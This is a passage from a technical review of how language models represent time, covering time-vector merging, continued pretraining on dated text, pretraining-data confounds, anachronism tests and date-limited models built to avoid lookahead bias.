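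The month-by-month training showed that more news also helps regardless of its date. Nylund and colleagues don't report a joint model trained on 47 million tokens drawn from all five years, which would show how much of the drop from 34.45 to 29.17 comes from covering more years. They also don't report an average of five models each trained on a random fifth of the pooled news, which would show how much of the soup's deficit comes from the dates.

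The uniform soup scored 10 points below a single-year model on party classification. The amount of data can't explain this gap, especially since averaging the first and last years had helped T5-3B on the same task. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changed every weight in T5-small and used a learning rate four times as high as for T5-3B. High learning rates can create error barriers between fine-tuned models, though nobody seems to have checked for them here. *TiMoE* (2025) avoids the problem by training a separate model for each two-year slice and combining the models' predictions instead of their weights.

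### Merging models as new data arrive

A time soup trains every model from the same base and merges them all at the end. Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, compared this with methods that merge along the way. Their framework, TIME (Temporal Integration of Model Expertise), splits the process into three choices, which one makes each time a new dataset arrives:

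- **Initialisation:** training can start from the base model, the latest fine-tuned model or a running average of past models.
- **Deployment:** users can get the latest fine-tuned model, a running average or a merge of all past models.
- **Merging rule:** the options include plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

The running average $\bar\theta$ mixes in each newly trained model $\theta_t$ with a fixed weight $w$:

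$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-w)\,\bar\theta_t+w\,\theta_t.$$

With $w=0.5$, the latest model counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.

Udandarao and colleagues ran their main experiments on a CLIP model with 150 million parameters and a sequence of 20 tasks, with extra runs on 50 and 100 tasks. They measured accuracy on 41 datasets that supplied the training tasks and on 22 others that tested whether the model kept its earlier abilities. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the two average accuracies. Their baseline was a single model trained on the tasks in order, with replay, which means training again on samples of earlier tasks and of pretraining data.

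| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Separate models, all merged | 54.6 |
| The same, with replay of earlier tasks | 58.2 |
| The same, with replay and more weight on later models | 58.9 |
| One model trained in sequence with replay | 59.1 |

The first row, which follows the same recipe as a time soup, does worst. It uses the best of several merging rules, which all gave similar results. Replay closed most of the gap to the baseline, and weighting closed nearly all of the rest. When Udandarao and colleagues ran another of their methods three times, the combined score had a standard deviation of 0.96, so the remaining gap of 0.2 points is well within the variation between runs.

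The choice of which weights to start training from and which to deploy mattered much more than the merging rule. With 20 tasks, using the running average for both gave the best balance between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities. Models using this strategy learned the new tasks about equally well with all seven merging rules tested. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, learned about as much with this strategy as with sequential fine-tuning and kept old abilities at least as well, often much better.

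The appendix results for 100 tasks are less clear than the paper's main text, which describes the running average as still the best choice. Starting every model from the base and deploying a running average did best on the combined score, while using the running average for both starting and deploying came third. Udandarao and colleagues kept the value of $w$ that suited 20 tasks, and a different value might have changed the order.

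"Time" in this study mostly means the order in which tasks arrive. The main sequence mixes concepts from different datasets at random, and another version presents one dataset after another. Neither follows change over calendar time, so the study can't show whether recent models should get more weight because the world has changed. Giving later models more weight could have helped simply because they had replayed data from more tasks.

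### Keeping only part of each update

When the running average is used for both initialisation and deployment, the formula can be written as

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\bar\theta_t+w\,(\theta_t-\bar\theta_t).$$

Each round therefore trains the current model and keeps only a fraction of the resulting task vector. *Task Vector Descent* studies this step in language models, with $\lambda$ in place of $w$. It calls the step partial integration, as opposed to full integration, which keeps the whole update. It also scales the optimizer's state, a record of past gradients that affects the next training steps.

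One experiment trained GPT-2 further on ten kinds of text, such as code and legal documents. The training data stayed the same, but the number of consecutive batches of one kind varied from 1 to 512. The table gives the average improvement over the ten kinds, in bits per token (higher is better), for stretches of 512 batches.

| Update | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Full ($\lambda=1$) | 0.386 |
| Full, with 0.6 times the learning rate | 0.412 |
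| Partial ($\lambda=0.6$) | 0.463 |

So partial integration helped, and a lower learning rate gave less than half that benefit. With one batch at a time, full integration was best and nearly matched training on shuffled data. This makes sense, because the longer a model trains on one kind of text, the further it drifts from the others.

Natural boundaries, in this case between books, gave a similar result. *Task Vector Descent* trained a model with 360 million parameters on 200 books, one after another, and measured its predictions on 50 other books after each training book. Keeping 40% of each update improved predictions by 12.1% more than full integration at its best learning rate. But at the lowest learning rate tested, partial integration made the results worse, since the full updates were already small. The books were in random order, so the experiment didn't test how language changes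 over the years.

When data from all periods are available from the start, training on them in shuffled order may still be better. In another experiment, which pretrained a small model from random weights, partial integration again beat full integration, but shuffled training beat both.

Partial integration needs a usable model partway along the update. *Task Vector Descent* found no marked barrier during fine-tuning on maths problems, even after 20,000 steps. It then tried a much larger update, interpolating between Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which had trained on about 5.5 trillion further tokens. The scores for the models with 7 billion parameters are in per cent:

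| Model | Programming problems | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| Interpolated, $\lambda=0.4$ | 18.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 68.8 | 65.1 |

Intermediate models also did worse than both endpoints at two smaller sizes. So someone updating a model over several years may be able to safely average small yearly fine-tunings but not two major releases, even if one release descends from the other.

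### Seasonal change in camera traps

In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected images with real dates from 546 fixed wildlife cameras and divided each camera's record into intervals of about 30 days. The background and the mix of species differ between intervals because plants grow, the light changes and animals migrate. At each interval, a model could train on all the labelled images so far and then had to identify the animals in the next interval.

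On 20 cameras, the pretrained model, BioCLIP 2, averaged 75.8% accuracy without any training on the site's images, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 53.2%, partly because each camera photographs a few species very often and most others rarely. Fine-tuning with LoRA and a loss that corrects for this imbalance raised accuracy to 82.2%. A model trained the same way on images from every interval, including later ones, reached 90.4% on held-out images, so change over time still seemed to lower accuracy by several points.

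Jeon and colleagues then tried to recover this loss on 50 other cameras. One method, WiSE-FT, interpolated between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Another, calibration, raised the scores of rare or missing species. A third used whichever past or current model did best on the next interval.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all data so far | 79.8 |
| With interpolation | 83.2 |
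| With calibration | 83.7 |
| With the best past or current model | 86.1 |
| Trained on all intervals | 87.0 |

Interpolation closed almost half of the gap to the model trained on all intervals. But Jeon and colleagues chose the settings for all three methods using results from the future intervals, to see how much each method could achieve. As with the search over analogy coefficients, choosing settings this way can't make the score worse. How to choose them in advance remains an open question.

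Choosing the best past model had the same advantage to a greater degree, because the choice could change at every interval. Still, its high score suggests that an older model can suit the next interval better than the newest one. Jeon and colleagues mention recurring seasons as a possible reason, which would fit the yearly pattern in Nylund and colleagues' monthly news models. A running average always gives the most weight to the latest model, so it can't follow a cycle like this.

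It is also hard to tell when to update a model. Jeon and colleagues built a test in which updating helped in half the cases and hurt in the other half. Where it hurt, the updated model averaged 65.3% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the old one. Across all cases, a simple rule based on the model's confidence averaged 75.9%, and another based on how unusual the new images looked averaged 76.4%. Deciding at random gave 77.4%, and always making the right decision would have given 87.8%.

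### Continued pretraining on dated text

An alternative to merging is to keep training one model on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* did this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training text was about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages crawled after the model's cutoff, and the test questions came from daily news. On average, macro F1 rose by 4.3 points on questions about events after the cutoff and by 2.7 points on earlier events. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they use the learning rate that worked best for each model.

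Averages like these can hide forgetting, so the study also counted how many answers changed. The table shows these counts as a percentage of all questions, averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, before cutoff | 16.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| True/false, after cutoff | 18.7 | 14.1 | 4.6 |
| Multiple choice, before cutoff | 6.8 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
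| Multiple choice, after cutoff | 7.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the models learned about new events, since almost all of the net gain is on questions about events after the cutoff. The true/false results aren't good evidence of this, because the models improved at least as much on older events. Some of that gain may come from getting better at true/false questions in general. Training on similar pages from before the cutoff would help separate the two effects, as it did in Luu and colleagues' experiment with scientific terms.

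*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* attributes the gains on older events mainly to repeated web pages. Only 30–40% of the addresses in the crawls were new; the rest had been crawled before, and their pages might or might not have changed. The training data therefore included a lot of older material, which works as replay. A collection of only new articles might cause more forgetting.

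Even with this replay, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained, across 191 comparisons covering different models and settings. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. General abilities held up better. Each model's average over 13 standard tests stayed within one point of the original, although one model lost six points on a test of common sense.

Each model was trained on a single machine with eight H200 GPUs. This takes little compute compared with pretraining, but far more than averaging models that already exist. A broader set of 40 billion tokens brought no further gain for two of the three models trained on it. LoRA worked about as well as full training at ranks of 128 or more and saved memory, but it took about as long.

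*TiC-LM* (2025) tested continued pretraining over many more periods, using 114 Common Crawl snapshots of the web in date order. The best approach combined a suitable learning-rate schedule with replay of older text. Its perplexity across all months nearly matched that of a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less compute. Replay requires the older text, so it can't help someone who has only the yearly models.

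## How the base model's pretraining data confound time edits

A time vector is the change in a base model's weights from fine-tuning on text from one period. Most base models are pretrained on huge snapshots of the web, and a 2019 snapshot includes plenty of text from 2014, so the base model may already be partly adapted to 2014 before any fine-tuning. Because of this pretraining confound, an edited model's good performance on 2014 news may come from the edit, the pretraining or both.

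Suppose someone averages models fine-tuned on text from 2012 and 2016, and the result predicts the word "Ebola" well in news from 2014, the year of the large outbreak in West Africa. If the base model had trained on articles about the outbreak, the average may only have disturbed that knowledge less than either endpoint did, so its success wouldn't necessarily show that the line between the two models passes through 2014. Forecasts have the same problem, because a "future" period may come after the fine-tuning data but before the end of the pretraining data.

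### What T5 had already seen

The overlap is large for T5, the base model in Nylund and colleagues' experiments. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduces C4, T5's main training dataset, which was built from pages that the web archive Common Crawl collected in April 2019. A crawl copies whatever is online at the time, so C4 can include an article from 2012 as well as one from March 2019. C4 probably has more text from recent years, since older pages are more likely to have disappeared.

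The released T5 models were pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, while each yearly news model was fine-tuned on 47 million. If 0.005% of the pretraining tokens came from 2014 news, the pretraining data included about as much news from that year as the 2014 model's fine-tuning set.

The table compares the periods that Nylund and colleagues tried to reach with the date of the crawl.

| Test | Target years | Target years that C4 can cover |
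|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap, news and summaries | 2013–2015 | All |
| Filling a gap, party classification | 2016–2019 | Up to April 2019 |
| Updating an old model, summaries | 2013–2016 | All |
| Updating an old model, party classification | 2016–2020 | Up to April 2019 |

Only the party classification tests use data from after the pretraining crawl, covering most of 2019 and all of 2020. The paper gives two ranges for its news data, 2012–2021 and 2012–2016, but the reported news results stop at 2016. The code release, *lm weights encode time* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2024), includes news up to 2020.

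Tweets are a partial exception. Raffel and colleagues discarded pages with fewer than five sentences and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which must have removed many tweets. But T5 could still have learned about the same politicians and events from ordinary articles.

Nylund and colleagues checked for overlap between their training and test sets. Less than 2% of test tweets and less than 0.1% of test news articles contained phrases from the fine-tuning text. They didn't compare the test sets with C4, T5's pretraining data, which may contain some test articles word for word. Even a perfect check for copies would leave most of the confound in place, because T5 could have learned about an event from other articles about it.

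Summarisation has a further complication, because the base model had probably already trained on summarising news. Google Research's *Models*, a list of the released T5 versions, states that the original models also trained on several labelled tasks during pretraining, including CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with summaries. A later version, T5 1.1, was pretrained only on C4. Nylund and colleagues don't specify which version they used, but it was probably the original. They call their model T5-3B, a size that was renamed "XL" in T5 1.1, and their release labels the smaller models with the original sizes of 60 and 770 million parameters.

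Labelled tasks also made up a much larger share of training for T5-small than for T5-3B, because Raffel and colleagues counted the unlabelled text as 710,000 examples for T5-small and 33.5 million for T5-3B when setting the mix of tasks. This is another reason not to attribute differences between the two models to size alone. Classifying tweets by party was not among the labelled tasks.

### A one-weight example

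A model with a single weight illustrates how the base model can affect time edits. Suppose the best value of the weight for a given year is that year minus 2012, so it is 0 for 2012, 4 for 2016 and 6 for 2018. Suppose also that fine-tuning on a year moves the weight halfway from the base model's value to that year's best value.

Suppose base model A has a weight of 6 because its pretraining data included text from 2018, and base model B has a weight of 2. Someone fine-tunes each model separately on text from 2012 and text from 2016, then extends the line through the two resulting weights to 2018.

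| | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned on 2012 | 3 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2016 | 5 | 3 |
| Time vectors for 2012 and 2016 | −3 and −1 | −1 and +1 |
| Cosine between the time vectors | +1 | −1 |
| Difference between the time vectors | 2 | 2 |
| Extrapolated to 2018 (best value 6) | 6 | 4 |

In both cases the weight rises by 2 over four years, so the extrapolation adds another 1 for the next two. With base A, the forecast for 2018 is perfect, but the edit gained nothing because the unedited base model already had this weight. Fine-tuning pulled the weight back towards 2012 and 2016, and extrapolation only undid this. With base B, the forecast is less accurate, falling short by 2, but the edit helped, since the unedited base was off by 4 and the 2016 model by 3.

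Interpolation can mislead in the same way. The best value for 2014 is 2, and the midpoint of the two fine-tuned models is 4 for base A and 2 for base B. This time base B's midpoint is exactly right, and it again equals the unedited base. Base A's midpoint is off by 2, while the 2012 model is off by 1.

To see which conclusions hold for any base, let $f$ be the fraction of the distance that fine-tuning covers (one half in the example) and $b_t$ the best value for year $t$. Then

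$$\theta_t=(1-f)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+f\,b_t,\qquad \theta_k-\theta_j=f\,(b_k-b_j).$$

The base model drops out of the difference between two years' models. The direction and speed of change from one year to the next are therefore the same for both bases, and so is the distance between two years' models. If the best value changes at a steady rate, extrapolating to year $s$ gives

$$\theta_k+\frac{s-k}{k-j}\,(\theta_k-\theta_j)=(1-f)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+f\,b_s,$$

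which is exactly the weight that fine-tuning on year $s$ would have produced. This also holds for both bases, since fine-tuning on 2018 gives 6 with base A and 4 with base B. What remains is an error of $(1-f)(\theta_{\text{pre}}-b_s)$, which depends entirely on how far the base model was from the target year to begin with.

Conclusions drawn from cosines depend on the base model. Changing the base moved the cosine from one extreme to the other, even though the two years and the distance between their models stayed the same. Real time vectors have millions of coordinates, so a different base is unlikely to have such a drastic effect. But a shift that all years share, such as a move away from a base model pretrained on much later text, makes all the vectors more alike. Fine-tuning T5 on news probably adds another shared shift, because T5 was pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text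 and had to learn to continue a text instead. The absolute cosines between T5's yearly vectors are therefore a poor measure of how similar the years were, and distances between the models are a safer one.

The base model also affects scores when one compares only fine-tuned models. With base A, the model fine-tuned on 2014 has a weight of 4 and is off by 2 on its own year, so the 2012 model scores better on 2014. A base model with much later text shifts every fine-tuned model toward later years, so the best model for a given year can be one fine-tuned on an earlier year.

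The algebra also assumes that fine-tuning covers the same fraction of the distance for every year. Suppose base B moves only a quarter of the way towards 2016, because that year's names and topics are new to it, but halfway towards 2012. The fine-tuned weights are then 2.5 and 1, and their difference is 1.5 instead of 2, so even the difference depends on what the base model was pretrained on. Real networks probably behave similarly. In Rahamim and colleagues' merging experiments, for instance, a factual correction was more likely to survive if the base model had already come close to giving the right answer.

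Madaan and colleagues' failed forecasts have the same confound, since they used T5 on news from 2012 to 2016. T5's exposure to those years helps the latest model as well as the extrapolated ones, so it needn't favour extrapolation. If the loss grows with the square of the error, extrapolating to 2018 lowers the loss by 1 with base A and by 5 with base B. An edit gains less when the base model was already trained on text from the target period. This could hide a small benefit of extrapolation, but it doesn't explain why the extrapolated models usually did worse than the latest one.

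### The year implied by verb tense

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measured how firmly pretraining fixes a model's place in time, using unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there". A model should continue with "was" or "were" if the year is in the past and with "is", "are" or "will" if it isn't. The model's implicit present year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones.

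In 13 base models, the implied year differed from the pretraining cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It also changed with the training data. OLMo 2 has two pretraining stages, a long one on general web text and then a shorter one on selected text. The 1-billion-parameter model's implied year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counting how often each verb form followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training data gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

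A cutoff is still a crude description of what a model has seen. An older method based on perplexity on dated text estimated a cutoff of October 2018 for the same OLMo 2 model, more than five years too early. The tense test is also narrow, because when prompts named an event instead of a year, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics, models mostly used the past tense even for events after their cutoff. The test therefore measures a link between year numbers and verb tense rather than a general sense of what has happened.

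The study then tried to change both the year a model implies and the year it states when asked. The simplest method was to put a target year in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). When asked for the year, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with such prompts answered correctly for 94.6% of 351 targets, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7% of cases. Some larger models did better, but the best, Qwen3.5 27B, matched only 53.3% of the targets.

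Another method fine-tuned the base model on instructions in which every number from 1000 to 9999 had been raised or lowered by a fixed amount. Two other methods edited small parts of the weights directly, one aimed at the stated year and the other at verb tense. The table gives the results for six of the eight target years.

| Target | Shifted fine-tuning: stated | Shifted fine-tuning: tense | Edit to stated year: stated | Edit to stated year: tense | Edit to tense: stated | Edit to tense: tense |
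|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

Fine-tuning always changed the stated year, but the implied year matched the target exactly in only one of the eight cases, when the target was 2029. Only the edit aimed at verb tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, and it left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. This may be partly because the stated and implied years rely on different parts of the network. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, swapping a single direction in the activations at the year's last token was enough to change the tense. For the stated year, the important tokens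 and layers varied with the wording of the question.

Fine-tuning failed mainly when the target was in the past. For 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017, the implied year was always 2020. The study counts 2017 as a near miss because the result is only three years off, but the 1988 target also produced 2020, so the fine-tuning probably had no effect. Future targets worked much better, with 2041 producing 2040 and 2058 producing 2050. This may be because pretraining text contains many sentences that put 2005 in the past and very few about 2045, so there was less to overwrite when the target was in the future.

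These edits are not time vectors, because the fine-tuning data contained altered year numbers but no text from the target year. A model fine-tuned on 2012 news is trained on thousands of articles in which 2012 is the present, and it might well shift its verb tenses. This would be easy to check, because *lm weights encode time* also includes versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on yearly and monthly news, and GPT-2 can complete the test sentences directly.

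Two points still apply to time vectors. Fine-tuning can change a base model's answers without removing every trace of its pretraining period, so success on one measure doesn't show that the whole model has moved to the new period. A 2012 vector also has to move T5 back from 2019, and moving backward was harder in these experiments.

### Anachronism after fine-tuning

Traces of the pretraining data are easier to see when the jump in time is larger. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked whether a modern model can write like an author from 1905 to 1914. Historians might use such a model to simulate how people thought, which would be risky if the model brought in ideas from later decades.

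They first gave GPT-4o passages from books of that period and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then used a smaller language model, which they had trained to estimate when a text was written, to date both the continuations and real passages. They compared the two distributions of estimated dates using a measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical.

| Source of the text | Difference from real passages |
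|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example in the prompt | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |

Prompting failed, even with more examples. Fine-tuning seemed to work, but the fine-tuned model came slightly closer to the real passages than GPT-1914 did, and GPT-1914 can't contain later ideas because it wasn't trained on later text. The judge therefore can't distinguish a model without modern knowledge from one that merely writes in the right style.

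For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues picked 250 passages on subjects that people understand differently today. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus when the entry was written and now attribute to a lack of vitamins. They turned the passages into questions and answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of them at a time, keeping the rest for testing. Expert readers then saw four answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real book.

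| Source | Share of times chosen |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| Real book from 1905–1914 | 56% |

Readers chose either the fine-tuned model or a real book in 128 of 149 cases, with 45 votes for the model and 83 for the books. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, each would have received about 64. Fine-tuning helped, but it didn't make the model pass for a writer of the period.

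The test doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from anachronism, because readers may also have noticed dull or generic writing. When experts were asked earlier to judge anachronism directly, they often disagreed and found the task hard even with research. They rated 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers as plausible for 1914, but Underwood and colleagues had no matching figure for real passages.

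Two hundred passages are also very little text. A yearly time vector comes from tens of millions of tokens and only has to shift the model by a few years, not a century, so it may leave less of the base model's later knowledge intact. The automatic judge is the more worrying problem for anyone who works with time vectors, because perplexity has a similar weakness. Perplexity improves when a model gets better at predicting the words of a 2012 article, but it doesn't get worse if the model can also name the president elected in 2016.

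### ProgressGym's historical models

For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 GB of text from 1221 to 2022 and made a separate model for each century from the 13th to the 21st, in two sizes. The models were meant to stand in for people of past centuries, so that researchers could test whether AI systems can keep up with changing moral values.

Each of these models started as Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text. For each one, Qiu and colleagues continued pretraining on text from a single century, then taught the model to follow instructions using about 3,000 examples. GPT-4 had selected these examples because they expressed no values and could have come from any time in the past thousand years. This kept obviously modern content out of the instructions, but it couldn't remove what Llama 3 had already learned.

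Modern language also entered through the historical text. To clean up scanning errors, Qiu and colleagues passed the text through Mistral 7B, another modern model, and told it to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. A 13th-century model made this way learns little about how people wrote then, though it may learn something about their beliefs, as far as these survive the translation.

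Qiu and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire of about 5,000 items and turned the answers into scores on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. Models from distant centuries generally had less similar worldview scores, but all nine models scored very similarly on basic moral principles. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these principles have stayed fairly stable throughout history. However, the models share the same base and instruction training, so their scores would also be similar if the historical text had hardly changed them. The questionnaire results are consistent with both explanations. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

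This also makes the results of ProgressGym's forecasting test hard to interpret. The test presents the centuries in order and rewards a method for producing models whose values resemble those of later centuries. A method that only followed the current century scored highest, with 31.7 out of a possible 45, while methods that projected the trend forward reached at most 31.3. If all the historical models share much of Llama 3's modern outlook, a model can score well without any forecasting, just as base A in the example was right about 2018 before anyone edited it. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory, and a 0.4-point difference wouldn't mean much anyway.

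### What a shared base can't explain

Comparing models with the same pretraining addresses much of this problem. All of Nylund and colleagues' models of a given size start from the same T5, so if the 2013 model predicts 2013 news better than the 2016 model does, pretraining alone can't explain the difference. It must come from the text used for fine-tuning. Nylund and colleagues also scored each model relative to the average for the test period, which removes any advantage that all the models share, such as one from T5 having seen a lot of text from 2015.

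The monthly results support the reply. Each of the 58 models did best on its own month, and nothing in a 2019 web crawl could give the March 2014 model a specific advantage on March 2014. The results also show no sign of the drag in the one-weight example, where the best model for a given year was one fine-tuned on an earlier year. A real network has many more weights, and fine-tuning can apparently adjust some of them to fit the details of one month without moving everything else.

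Fine-tuning leaves information about its period in the weights. Fine-tuning on text from 2013 could teach the model new things about that year, or it could make the model rely more on what it had already learned about 2013 from C4. Either way, the 2013 model would do best on 2013 text. The difference matters when the base model has never seen the target period, because then fine-tuning can help only by teaching it something new.

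The tweets from 2020 provide some evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something new. On these tweets, the T5-small model fine-tuned on 2020 had a clearly lower perplexity than the one fine-tuned on 2015. All of the tweets are later than T5's pretraining crawl, so the improvement must have come from fine-tuning. This is hardly surprising, however, because the 2020 model was trained on tweets from the same year.

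This evidence matters more for edits that target a period without training on its text, but it is missing for them. In the gap-filling tests with yearly models, all the missing years for news and summaries fall before the crawl, as do three of the four for party classification. The crawl covers only the first few months of the fourth, 2019. The monthly tests used news from 2012 to 2016, which also predates the crawl.

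The monthly news data in *lm weights encode time* would allow a cleaner test, because they run to December 2020, 20 months past T5's pretraining crawl. One could fine-tune one copy of T5 on news from January 2020 and another on news from December 2020, interpolate between the two, and test the result on the months in between. If the gains were as large as those for earlier years, T5's pretraining data could not explain them.

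## Date-limited models and other controls for a fair test

The most direct way to remove the pretraining confound is to pretrain a base model only on text written before the test periods begin. Much of the work on such date-limited models comes from finance, where researchers call this problem lookahead bias. If a model trained in 2024 predicts share prices well from 2015 headlines, it may have interpreted the headlines, or it may have trained on reports of what happened next. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found evidence of this bias when models predicted companies' risks from the companies' calls with investors and election winners from candidates' biographies.

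### Pretraining up to a date

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each yearly cutoff from 1999 on. They started with 7 billion tokens from before 2000 and added another 65 billion dated up to 2024. The models form two series, ChronoBERT, which turns text into lists of numbers, and ChronoGPT, which predicts the next token.

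Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, instead trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They dated web pages by when Common Crawl copied them, so a page dated 2015 may have been written much earlier but can't describe anything that happened in 2016. Each model took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built larger models on the same principle.

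Other models have much earlier cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. The text came to only 54 billion tokens, so they trained on it about 2.6 times over. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930.

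The last two columns of the table give accuracy in per cent on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. Guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 XL, an ordinary model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, is included for comparison. The scores in the first three rows are for instruction-tuned versions with a 2024 cutoff.

| Models | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Cutoffs | Score | GPT-2 XL |
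|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | about 70 billion | Yearly, 1999–2024 | 40.7 | 50.8 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion each | Yearly, 2013–2024 | 53.6 | 50.8 |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | 4 billion | up to 1 trillion | Yearly, up to 2024 | 63.3 | 50.8 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 36.1 | 48.8 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 49.8 | 48.8 |

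A recent cutoff reduces ability only slightly at this scale. The 2024 DatedGPT averaged 41.8 over seven tests, and SmolLM, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 41.1. DatedGPT's lead comes entirely from an instruction-following test. On the other six tests, SmolLM averaged 45.4 and DatedGPT 42.9. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that its models come close to Gemma 3 4B and the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, so more data and parameters shrink this loss further.

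The historical models lose much more performance, since Talkie needs 13 billion parameters to match GPT-2 XL. Some of this gap comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 and Qwen3 4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie also has a modern counterpart, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same amount of text from the modern web. The modern model does better on standard tests, but removing questions that make no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halves its lead.

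### Testing for leaks

Filtering by date can fail in ways that are hard to spot. TypewriterLM gave correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other series that the library had catalogued under the year of their first volume.

Instruction tuning can also bring in later knowledge, because modern people or models usually write the examples. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to reject any example that required knowledge from after 1999. The DatedGPT and TypewriterLM teams were stricter and allowed answers to contain only words from a document of the right period, plus function words such as "the" and "and".

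One way to check for leaks is to plot perplexity by date. On company headlines, the perplexity of the DatedGPT model with a 2020 cutoff began to rise steadily at the cutoff. Luo and colleagues ran the same check with short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Perplexity rose from around the cutoff for each of the historical models, but not for Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such cutoff. This check catches leaks of large amounts of text, but a few stray volumes would hardly change the average.

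Questions about later events can catch smaller leaks. In the instruction-tuning paper, He and colleagues gave ChronoGPT three successive US presidents and asked for the next. Across all the versions, none of the 73 answers about elections after the cutoff was correct. However, 16 of the 83 answers about earlier elections were also wrong. A weak model can pass this kind of test whether or not its data leaked, so the score on later events means little without the score on earlier ones. These are the percentages of events that three historical models could describe correctly in Luo and colleagues' more lenient marking:

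| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM (cutoff 1875) | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| TypewriterLM, one of two tuned versions | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 53.3 | 0.9 |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the cleanest record because it can recall almost nothing.

A model can answer questions with few possible answers correctly without having trained on the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model a company and a date but no news, so that any definite answer has to come from its training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used a similar test for the US economy, asking whether growth in a given quarter was above 2%. It scored models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A ChronoGPT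 model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. A model's general associations with dates can happen to match how the economy did in different eras, so the right baseline is a model that can't have trained on the answers, rather than chance. Six of seven modern models still beat such a baseline on the same questions.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a common method for guessing whether a model trained on a document, based on the probability the model assigns to the document's least likely words. The method mostly sorted documents by era and type. Searching the training data for exact passages worked better where the data were public. For OLMo 2, this search showed that the central-bank documents in the data stopped in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

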